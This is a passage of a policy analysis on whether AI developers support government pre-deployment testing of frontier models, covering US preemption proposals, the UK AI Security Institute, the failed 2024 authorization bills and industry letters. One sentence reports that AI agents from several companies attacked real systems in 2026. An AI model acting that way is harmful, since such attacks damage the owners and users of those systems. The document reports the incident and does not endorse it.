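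This argument supports federal testing more than it supports blocking state laws. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, and it does not require the state to test models for weapons knowledge. A developer can comply with it and still submit the same model to the center for testing. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the three states' transparency rules are nearly identical. It would be stronger if other states adopted conflicting rules.

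Critics think the exchange protects the industry. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the present floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it replaces. The 2025 moratorium deserved that criticism because it would have removed state protections without adding federal ones. OpenAI's first proposal was little better, because under it companies would only have shared their models.

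The criticism fits the 2026 proposals less well. The June draft would have imposed audits and fines that no state had fully matched, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have preferred the moratorium. The critics' best remaining point is that preemption would also block future state laws, which Congress might not replace. Bullock expects that without preemption, states would pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as models become more dangerous.

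### Whether the exchange would protect the center

Relief from state laws helps a testing body only if the relief ends when the testing does, and the main proposals differ on this point.

| Proposal | Testing or audits | Relief from state laws | If the testing body closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Voluntary, with no required result | For companies that take part | Unclear |
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ten years in the House version | Relief would continue |
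| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits and pressure through grants | No change |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Compulsory before release, with a deadline | State laws on the same risks | Relief would probably continue |
| House draft, June 2026 | Evaluations by the center and private audits | State laws on model development, for three years | Relief would continue until it expired |
| Cantwell, October 2026 | Continuous tests and an audit before release | None among her principles | No relief to lose |

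A testing requirement can fail to give companies a reason to defend government testing, as OpenAI's 2026 plan shows. In a markup of the plan's text, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that developers could release a model if the center missed its deadline. If budget cuts left the center short of staff, it would miss more deadlines, but companies could still launch their models without delay and keep their relief from state law. A developer that found the tests a nuisance might even prefer an underfunded center to a well-funded one.

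The three-year limit in the House draft would have worked somewhat better. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the oversight rules would have expired together with the preemption. Companies would therefore have had to ask Congress to renew both, and legislators could have refused if the center had weakened. This would have given developers some reason to keep the center working, but mostly as the deadline approached.

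Congress could tie relief from state laws more closely to testing by preempting those laws only for models that the center had tested, and only while the center had the money and staff to test them. Developers would then have a reason to defend the center's budget every year. So would a president who disliked state AI laws, because closing the center would bring those laws back into force.

Even that design would do more to keep the center open than to keep its tests rigorous. A company would keep its relief as long as testing continued, even if the tests became shallow, and it would have good reason to lobby for shallow ones. Congress would need to set a minimum depth of testing, require publication of the main findings, and make relief depend on fixing serious problems. The companies would probably resist some of these conditions, and their resistance would indicate how much they had supported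 testing for the sake of relief.

The incentive also depends on how burdensome state laws are. SB 53 is a light law that Anthropic endorsed and OpenAI now recommends as a model for Congress, so neither company would gain much by escaping it. They could gain a great deal by escaping a future law like SB 1047 that could stop a release. Developers would therefore have the most reason to defend the center when states are threatening strict laws, and much less when they are not.

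## Britain, where there are no state laws to displace

Britain helps show how much the hope of preemption matters. Parliament makes most product safety law for the whole country, so a developer that gives UK AISI access to its models cannot expect relief from regional rules in return. If developers supported government testing mainly to escape state laws, they would have had little reason to work with UK AISI.

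The companies could still hope to gain credibility, technical findings, government contracts and help with building data centers. Cooperating early may also help a company shape a later law or make one seem unnecessary.

### The Bletchley undertakings

In June 2023, before the institute existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Broader commitments followed on November 2 at the Bletchley Park summit. Ten companies took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Ten countries and the European Union joined them.

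The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's outcome, says participants recognized the importance of bringing governments together with those developing AI in their countries to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models for risks to national security, safety and society. It says tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The participants also shared an ambition to work together to put the session's outcomes into practice.

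The statement does not commit any company to handing over a model, but Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. In a press release, the UK Government presented it as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies.

The statement was also ambiguous about which government should do the testing. Governments accepted a role in ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries", which for most of the ten companies meant the United States. Countries whose people only used the models remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, and could expect to receive test results where sharing them was safe. Britain had set up an institute to test mostly American models, but the statement gave the American government a better claim to test them.

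### Disputes over access in 2024

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that developers were pressing the institute to speed up its tests and wanted to know what the tests involved, how long they would take and how feedback would work. The government replied that it would share findings with developers and expected them to act on any risks before launch.

In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without it, and OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to their upcoming models. Anthropic's Jack Clark said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy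 a separate tester in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Company insiders told Politico they feared setting a precedent that other governments would follow.

That fear was reasonable, because one British test might take a few weeks of staff time, but twenty countries asking for the same could seriously delay a launch. The fear also suggests that some companies objected less to government testing than to testing by a foreign government.

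Members of Parliament took a harsher view. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before deployment. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had broken the summit agreement by refusing access. The charge of a broken agreement fits Sunak's description of the deal better than it fits the text the companies had accepted. The committee still favored leaving AI mainly to each industry's existing regulators, as it explained in its notice *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

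### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic found a way to do pre-deployment testing within two months. When it released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024, it announced that UK AISI had tested the model before deployment and shared the results with the American institute. The announcement did not include the results.

This happened two months before the first American testing agreements and nine months before OpenAI asked the White House to preempt state laws in exchange for testing. California's SB 1047 was already before the state legislature, but a private report to two governments would have been a poor argument against the bill. A desire for preemption is therefore unlikely to explain Anthropic's decision.

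Fear of a British law is harder to rule out as a motive. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology secretary, had said that a Labour government would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one and make companies share their test data. Labour was far ahead in the polls and won the election on July 4. Anthropic may have hoped to influence that law, or it may just have solved the practical problems that Clark had described. Politico's report had also made it embarrassing to do nothing.

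### A new name and a series of memoranda

On February 14, 2025, Kyle, by then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

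The new remit suited developers fairly well, because no company can win an argument over findings on political bias. But the change was smaller than the new name suggests. Weapons and hacking had been central to the testing from the start, and the AI Security Institute kept some of its work on AI's effects on society. Its website features a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which the journal *Science* published after the change.

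Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government on the day of the announcement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within the year.

| Developer | Testing and safety research | Other matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued work with the institute on capabilities and security risks | Use of AI in public services |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | A program for sharing technical information with the institute | Use of AI in government; possible investment in data centers |
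| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Joint research on monitoring models' reasoning and on AI's emotional and economic effects; shared access to models and data | A parallel agreement gave British scientists priority access to its research tools |

The British memoranda are looser than the American agreements of 2024, which provided for access to each company's major new models. They are not legally binding, and they mainly promise research and the exchange of information. They also combine testing with business. A company that wants the health service or the courts to use its models has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the institute, but ministers who want the company's data centers have reason not to complain if it skips a test.

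Developers can also gain standing with ministers without helping the institute, by hiring people with government contacts. Those contacts would keep their value if the institute closed. Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa is Lord Booth-Smith, formerly Sunak's chief of staff. In the summer of 2026 the company gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who still chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

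Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies submit their models. In January 2026 the government received a written question in Parliament about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had matched the early access that Google DeepMind gave to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give "a running commentary on models being tested". This protects commercial secrets, but it also makes it harder to notice if a company has stopped cooperating.

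### Washington's request in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without a British test. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British testers until the American government had reviewed them. The reason given was "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

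The interruption was short. On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But if the Americans test first and the launch date stays fixed, the British could receive a model only days before launch, which is too little time for expert red-teaming.

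The request also shows how little the British government could offer in exchange. It could not threaten either company with a penalty, while the US government had restricted exports of an Anthropic model three months earlier. A developer that values its British partnership may still comply when its own government objects.

### The plan for binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's program, mentioned legislation on these models but announced no bill. In November Kyle said he would legislate in 2025. The law would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length public body, which ministers do not run from day to day.

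*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle was planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright. This pushed legislation back to 2026 at the earliest and tied a fairly narrow testing law to a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

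Pressure for a law returned in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from several companies attacked real systems. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body covering the whole supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Ministers avoided committing themselves. In a letter to another committee chair, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A security package in October included some changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping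 New AI Security Plans*.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the most detailed case for a law. The MPs praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release. It also does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or act when the institute judges a model less safe than the company does. They listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and halt their deployment.

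Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, joined in on December 5, calling for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She compared this to safety checks in aviation and medicine. She also contrasted the institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, or about £25,000 for every pound the institute receives.

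A day later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued a British law could do little to restrain developers in the United States and China, and might leave Britain without access to their technology. The government instead hopes to agree on common safeguards, including a proposed "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has not ruled out introducing protections before those talks end.

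Reynolds has a point, because a company could launch later in Britain than elsewhere, or not at all. That risk seems small if the law only requires tests that most leading developers already accept, and much larger if it lets the institute block a release. The September episode supports his caution better than the companies' own preferences do. Under a compulsory scheme, an American developer might have to choose between obeying British law and satisfying the White House, and it would probably side with the White House.

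### Whether developers wanted a law

There is no known evidence that developers campaigned for a statutory institute in Britain, as several did for the American one in 2024, or that they openly campaigned against it. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2024 that Kyle had assured large technology companies that his bill would stay narrow. This suggests that the companies worried about a broad bill, but not that they opposed the part about the institute.

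The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later listed possible questions for the companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether the law should require safety testing before release. Executives from all four companies gave evidence on October 13, according to the committee's notice *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The summary of the MPs' November report does not name any developer as a supporter of statutory access. Even a favorable answer at such a hearing would be weak evidence, because a company risks almost nothing by giving one.

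Anthropic's recent correspondence is a typical example of a company favoring both cooperation and regulation without endorsing powers for the tester. After METR published its heavily redacted assessment of the company's research, the committee's chair asked about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give MPs the missing material and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. She praised the partnership with UK AISI and cited Dario Amodei's principles for AI safety legislation, which include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. She did not ask for the institute to have a legal right to test models. Her letter answered a narrower question, so the omission proves little, but the letter was an easy opportunity to back the institute.

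The companies' silence also has an innocent explanation. Ministers never published a bill that developers could support, and the institute has had steady funding, so it has not needed their help. In Washington, several companies asked Congress to secure an institute whose tests would remain voluntary, whereas Kyle's plan combined more independence for the institute with binding duties for the companies. A developer could still have welcomed the independence and argued against the duties. That would have protected the testers from political interference with little downside for the developer, but there is no sign that any developer did so.

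### How much cooperation survives without preemption

In Britain, developers have given the government access to unreleased models, fixed the faults it found and done joint research with it, all without any relief from other laws. Fear of a British statute does not explain this cooperation well either. That fear should have faded after the bill stalled in February 2025, but the institute still tested Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 before release. Credibility, useful findings and good relations with ministers seem to have been enough reason for developers to cooperate.

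The comparison with Britain is imperfect because most of the companies are American and the British and American institutes share results. A developer may cooperate in Britain partly to look responsible in Washington, where it hopes for federal preemption of state laws. Still, Google DeepMind and Anthropic began submitting models to Britain before any company had publicly proposed testing in exchange for preemption.

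Companies have not cooperated dependably without preemption, as the missed tests of 2024 and 2026 show. Preemption might not have prevented those lapses, since no American law would reward a company for sending its models to London. The companies have also not visibly supported giving the tester legal powers. A British bill that required access to models but left release decisions to the companies would be a fair test of their attitude to such powers, because they would have to do little more than most of them say they already do.

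## The 2024 campaign to write the US institute into law

Unlike British ministers, members of the US Congress wrote legislation on AI testing in 2024. Six large developers signed a letter supporting the two bills. The letter is the industry's most visible support for a permanent testing body, but its strength as evidence depends on what the bills would have done and what else the companies did.

Supporters wanted a law because the institute might not survive the coming presidential election. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported soon afterwards that the institute's future was in some doubt unless Congress authorized it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that even "simple department-level action" could eliminate the institute.

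### What the bills would have done

Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, in April. H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, followed in September. Its main sponsors were Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

The Senate bill, as amended in committee, kept the name AI Safety Institute. It made the institute's mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. A separate part directed NIST and the Energy Department to offer developers voluntary tests of their models, giving priority to security dangers such as autonomous hacking and biological weapons. The testing program would have expired after seven years.

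The House bill, as introduced, renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. It listed evaluations among the activities the center "may" carry out, so it would have permitted testing without requiring it. NIST would have had to establish the center only if Congress provided the money, and the arrangement would have ended after six years. The bill authorized $10 million for fiscal 2025, which matched the institute's existing budget. The Senate bill's section on the institute did not specify an amount.

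Neither bill would have forced a company to submit a model, fix a fault or delay a launch, and neither would have displaced state AI laws. But both contained legal protections that would have appealed to developers.

The Senate bill would have let a company decide which of the material it gave the institute was confidential. Only the company and the institute could have seen that material, and public-records law would not have applied to it. The institute could have released only aggregated information that identified nobody. Read literally, these rules might have stopped testers from sharing a company's material with weapons experts in other agencies. A developer might also have tried to use them to block an embarrassing report, such as the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weak safeguards that the institutes published that November.

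The House bill would have barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company using information it gave NIST under the bill. A developer could have shown federal testers a weakness without worrying that California's regulators would act on the information. The clause did not mention private lawsuits, so an injured customer might still have obtained the same information in court.

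The House bill would also have given the testers some protection by applying federal scientific integrity rules to the center and letting employees, companies and members of the public report violations confidentially. Confidential reporting might have been useful in 2026, when some observers feared that politics would influence the center's findings.

In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) preferred the House bill's broader, more safety-focused mission but thought the Senate bill was more specific about how to assess models. Their main worry was that both bills described testing indirectly. The Senate bill, for instance, referred to "supporting" red-teaming, but they wanted the institute to be able to red-team models itself. They also expected that relying on voluntary cooperation would limit what either body could achieve.

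The Senate bill was stronger when Cantwell and Young introduced it. The original text gave the institute its own director and directed it to work with other agencies and private organizations to regularly evaluate capabilities. The substitute the committee adopted dropped both provisions. Axios (2024) reported that Cantwell and Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, were negotiating changes to the bills before the vote, so Cruz may have had more to do with the weakening than the companies did.

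### Cruz's objections and the committee votes

Cruz filed dozens of amendments. One would have replaced the Senate bill with a ten-year moratorium on rules like those in Biden's order, and no other senator supported it. At the committee's meeting on July 31, he called the proposed body "a radical AI Safety Institute" that White House officials and big technology companies would run. A Republican aide had already told Axios that Biden's AI policy showed signs of regulatory capture, and pointed to officials who had come from the industry.

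This criticism made the companies' support slightly awkward for the bill's sponsors. Each new endorsement showed that the institute did not threaten American business, but also gave Cruz another reason to call the institute a creature of big technology companies.

The committee rejected several of Cruz's amendments but accepted one about race and sex. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, the amendment directed the president to stop agencies from issuing guidance that, for example, AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). The committee split 19 to 7 the same day over a bill to give researchers access to computing power. A voice vote doesn't record individual positions, but it suggests that few members cared enough to record their opposition.

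The House science committee approved H.R. 9497 on September 11, also by voice vote, as Tech Policy Press reported. Neither bill received a floor vote.

### The three letters

The campaign began with a funding request. On April 23, 2024, more than 80 organizations asked the leaders of the congressional appropriations committees to meet NIST's $48 million request for AI-related work in fiscal 2025. The money would have supported the institute and NIST's wider work on AI research and standards. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the five groups that led the effort, said the signers also worried about recent budget cuts.

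On July 29, two days before the Senate committee met, more than 45 organizations signed a letter asking the leaders of the two committees to write the institute into law. The letter didn't name either bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized it with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*).

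The signers argued mainly on commercial grounds. They said that many businesses hesitated to adopt AI because they were unsure of the risks, and that small businesses could not design their own tests. An institute that brought experts together to write voluntary standards would, they argued, give businesses the confidence to buy AI. The signers cited NIST's privacy framework, which some companies had used to distinguish themselves from competitors. They reassured legislators that NIST "does not possess regulatory authority" and argued that companies' involvement would keep the standards from becoming too burdensome.

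The October 21 letter was shorter and went to the party leaders in both chambers. It had more than 60 signers, who endorsed S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 by name and asked Congress to agree on a final version before the end of the year. They wanted an institute focused on research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation", and asked for the resources to run it. They warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules for AI.

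The July letter had mentioned methods for evaluating models but not testing them before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements between the two letters, so the signers of the second letter were asking Congress to secure work the institute had already begun.

| Developer | April letter | July letter | October letter | Separately endorsed H.R. 9497 | Announced US testing agreement |
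|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | Yes | August 2024 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | Yes | May 2026 |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | August 2024 |
| xAI | No | No | No | No | May 2026 |

The separate endorsements appear on the House Science Committee's web page *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which also lists the developers Cohere and Scale AI. They suggest that Anthropic's and Google's absence in July did not reflect opposition to a law. Neither company is known to have explained its absence. Anthropic was already negotiating with the institute that summer, and its decision to submit a model to the British testers in June is better evidence of its attitude than a missing signature.

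Signing a letter did not reliably predict whether a company would let the institute test its models. Meta signed the letter calling for pre-deployment testing but has no announced agreement, while xAI signed none of the letters and became a partner.

### How the bills lapsed

After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, the sponsors had a few weeks left before the 118th Congress ended. Obernolte was still "very optimistic" and hoped to attach at least part of the legislation to the annual defense bill, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had recently cosponsored the Senate bill. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House's AI task force, was more doubtful, telling NOTUS, "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise." The bills did not guarantee any funding.

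House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had discussed a package of AI measures for the defense bill, but Axios (2024) reported on December 8 that it had not materialized. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, who he said had walked away after the election. Axios also reported that a few of them, including Cruz, had kept AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz regarded the institute bill as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation, and he was about to become the committee's chairman.

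Congress passed the defense bill on December 18. Its AI provisions mostly directed defense agencies to start pilot programs, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). On the same day, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, and the Congressional Budget Office sent the House its cost estimate for H.R. 9497. Both steps came too late, and the bills lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

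Young had already promised to try again and said he was "happy to call it something else". His next version dropped the words "Safety Institute" and called the body a center. Obernolte's 2026 bill also drew on the earlier work. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* reused the heading "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability".

### What the companies did besides signing

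Signing a letter takes only a few hours of staff time, and the October letter carried little political risk. Both bills had sponsors from both parties, and with more than 60 signers no company stood out. Signing was slightly riskier after Republicans had attacked Biden's order in their platform, but the signers appealed to American leadership and national security, which both parties favored.

A signature showed that a company had no serious objection to a permanent institute with roughly these powers, but not how much the company cared or which version it preferred. The October signers endorsed two bills with different missions, one of which contained Cruz's amendment against guidance on equity, so some signers probably disliked parts of what they endorsed.

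In the United States, organizations must file quarterly lobbying disclosures when they discuss specific laws with decision-makers or their staff, as *AI Lobby Expands* explains. But the forms do not give an organization's position or spending on each bill. A company that held one meeting on the institute and fifty on export controls could list both subjects on the same form.

The lobbying totals were small. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024* (2025) reports that Anthropic's federal lobbying rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2024. That covered every issue the company lobbied on, so it must have spent less than that on the institute. Anthropic later gave $20 million, nearly 28 times its federal lobbying spending for 2024, to a group that opposed preemption without strong safeguards. The comparison is a little unfair because the company was much smaller in 2024,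 but it shows how much more a developer can spend on an issue it treats as a priority.

The article also reports that OpenAI backed the House bill. No known testimony or published meeting record shows a developer's chief executive making the institute a main request. The clearest opportunity for riskier support came in November and December, when a few Republicans were blocking the legislation. A company could have pressed Cruz directly or told the incoming administration that it wanted the institute to survive. Either step would have reduced the company's goodwill with people who were about to control AI policy. Companies may have done this privately, but no public account shows that they did.

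### Whether the companies wanted a weak institute

A skeptic could explain the letters as an attempt to get a weak institute instead of a strong regulator, so that companies could point to government oversight that had no power over releases while they resisted binding rules. OpenAI signed the July letter three weeks before it publicly opposed California's SB 1047. In May 2023, Sam Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models, but the letter OpenAI signed 14 months later presented NIST's lack of regulatory authority as an advantage.

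*TIME* reported in the spring of 2024 that large technology companies publicly supported AI regulation but in private tended to ask officials for light-touch, voluntary rules. The article, which the forum user Espiritdescali reposted, relied on congressional staffers and advocates. It described the industry generally, so it does not show what any one developer said about these two bills.

But safety groups also signed the letters, and they had no interest in protecting the industry from regulation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, two sponsors of SB 1047, signed the July letter while that bill was before the California legislature and the October letter after the governor vetoed it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led both letters, has since criticized attempts to override state laws. In *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety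 Institute*, he described authorization as an "easy, bipartisan step" that Congress could take right away. These groups evidently saw a voluntary institute as a start that did not rule out stricter laws.

Supporters can also reply that a voluntary body was the most Congress might pass. Foster told NOTUS that Republicans would not sign on to anything that might cost money or look like regulation. Even these modest bills failed, so a compulsory version would almost certainly have failed too. In July the Senate committee did approve another bill, which would have put binding duties on some companies that used AI for high-stakes purposes, but it also lapsed. The companies' letters did not ask for that bill, but this proves little because it had little to do with testing frontier models.

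This reply does more to explain why safety groups accepted the bills than to explain the companies' preferences. What Congress would pass depended partly on what the industry asked for. If developers were privately recommending voluntary rules, as *TIME*'s sources said, they had helped make a voluntary institute look like the only option. A company that regretted the institute's lack of power could also easily have said so in its own endorsement, but none is known to have.

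The word "weak" is also too vague, because it could mean either incompetent or lacking authority. A company that wanted an incompetent institute would have had no reason to ask for $48 million for NIST, as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did, or for pre-deployment testing. Skilled testers give a developer useful findings and a more credible reputation. The letters are consistent with companies wanting an institute that was technically strong but had no authority over them. A developer that wanted this would defend the institute's staff and budget, but would become less enthusiastic if Congress tried to let it block releases.

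By 2026, at least OpenAI and Anthropic had moved beyond this position. Both were proposing compulsory testing, and Anthropic was willing to let the government stop a release. They may already have wanted this in 2024 but thought it impossible, or they may have changed their minds as models became more dangerous and states passed their own laws. The letters don't show which, because a company would have signed them in either case.

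## What the companies did when the institute was threatened in 2025

On January 20, 2025, less than three weeks after the bills lapsed, President Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden order that had led to the American institute's creation. Developers had endorsed the institute when the government supported it, and now had to decide whether to defend it to an administration that might close it.

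### The threat of mass dismissals

The institute remained after the order was revoked, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. On February 19 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted probationary workers, typically those with less than a year in their jobs, according to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. Because the institute was so new, most of its staff were on probation, and the cuts could have left it almost empty.

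Meyer quotes three defenders of the institute, all from nonprofits. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed up about a year earlier to help the institute develop its guidelines, but Meyer quotes none of them. One article can't establish that they all kept quiet, but there is no known public statement by a developer against the cuts that week.

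Some nonprofits had already tried to win over Howard Lutnick, who would decide the institute's future if confirmed as commerce secretary. Axios' *Commerce pick Lutnick gets tech nonprofit backing* (2025) reports that five of them, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported his nomination, partly because he favored NIST's work on standards. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and praised its understanding of AI.

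Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, led the Department of Government Efficiency, which was behind many of the administration's dismissals. There is no evidence that he singled out the institute, and xAI later became one of its testing partners.

In the first week of March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, far fewer than 500. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* does not say how many people the institute lost. NIST could still lose more staff, because agencies had yet to send the White House their plans for further layoffs. Lutnick's department had also fired hundreds of people at the federal weather and oceans agency, according to FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*.

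### Two letters to the commerce secretary

The industry's main response was *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), a letter that eight organizations sent Lutnick on March 10. The Software & Information Industry Association led the effort, according to i2Coalition, an internet infrastructure group that also signed. The other signers were the Computer & Communications Industry Association, Engine, TechNet, the Center for Data Innovation, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy. No frontier developer signed in its own name, although TechNet's members include many leading AI developers.

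The signers defended NIST's work on standards and its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. They traced this work to Trump's first term and warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would hurt American industry. They also accepted a "need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". They never mentioned the AI Safety Institute or the testing of models before release.

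The omission may have been tactical. The layoffs threatened all of NIST, so a letter that saved NIST's jobs would have helped the institute, which Ted Cruz had called radical, without drawing attention to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy had both criticized the reported cuts in February, so they had not lost interest in the institute. But Lutnick could have done everything the signers asked and still closed the institute.

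The Information Technology Industry Council helped organize the July 2024 letter supporting the institute. In March 2025 it joined another coalition, which defended NIST's cybersecurity work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Industry coalition urges Commerce Secretary Lutnick to prioritize funding NIST cyber efforts*.

Signing through a trade association lowers the political risk to a company, because officials can't easily tell which members wanted the letter. But many members must accept the wording, so anything controversial is likely to be cut.

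A letter that did name the institute had much less influential signers. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized it on March 6 under the name AI Innovators Alliance and addressed it to Lutnick and David Sacks. The signers were the group's executive director and 20 founders, executives and investors, mostly from small technology companies. The AI Innovators Alliance (2025) argued that the government needed better ways to measure what frontier models could do and where companies could safely use them, and that the institute's role was to provide this knowledge. The signers warned that without American standards, investors would hesitate and Europe or China would write the rules.

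They also asked for wider access to computing for researchers and more technical talent in government. In *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, MacKenzie presented the letter as a defense of federal programs that help start-ups.

These companies had little direct stake in frontier model testing, but they could benefit from standards and from knowing more about the models they built on. The frontier developers had more at stake and far more influence. Their absence is only weak evidence against them, because the alliance presented itself as a voice for "small tech" and may not have invited them.

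### What developers asked for in the Action Plan

On February 6 the administration had invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. NITRD's official page for the consultation contains 10,068 responses. The consultation allows a fairer comparison than the letters because every developer could make requests to the same officials, at the same time and with little effort.

In its submission of March 6, Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to "preserve the AI Safety Institute" and build on its agreements with developers. It wanted NIST to work with defense and intelligence agencies on a protocol for testing powerful models systematically, and it asked for classified computing facilities and a team of specialists. It also wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. As a reason for concern, it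 cited its own tests, which had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at some tasks relevant to biological weapons. Exercises with the American and British institutes had supported that finding.

Anthropic presented nearly all of this as national security. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compares the approach to hiding a pill in peanut butter, and notes that the company used the word "safety" only when discussing the institute. Its author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic.

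OpenAI also named the institute, but Lehane suggested "reimagining" it as part of an exchange for relief from state laws.

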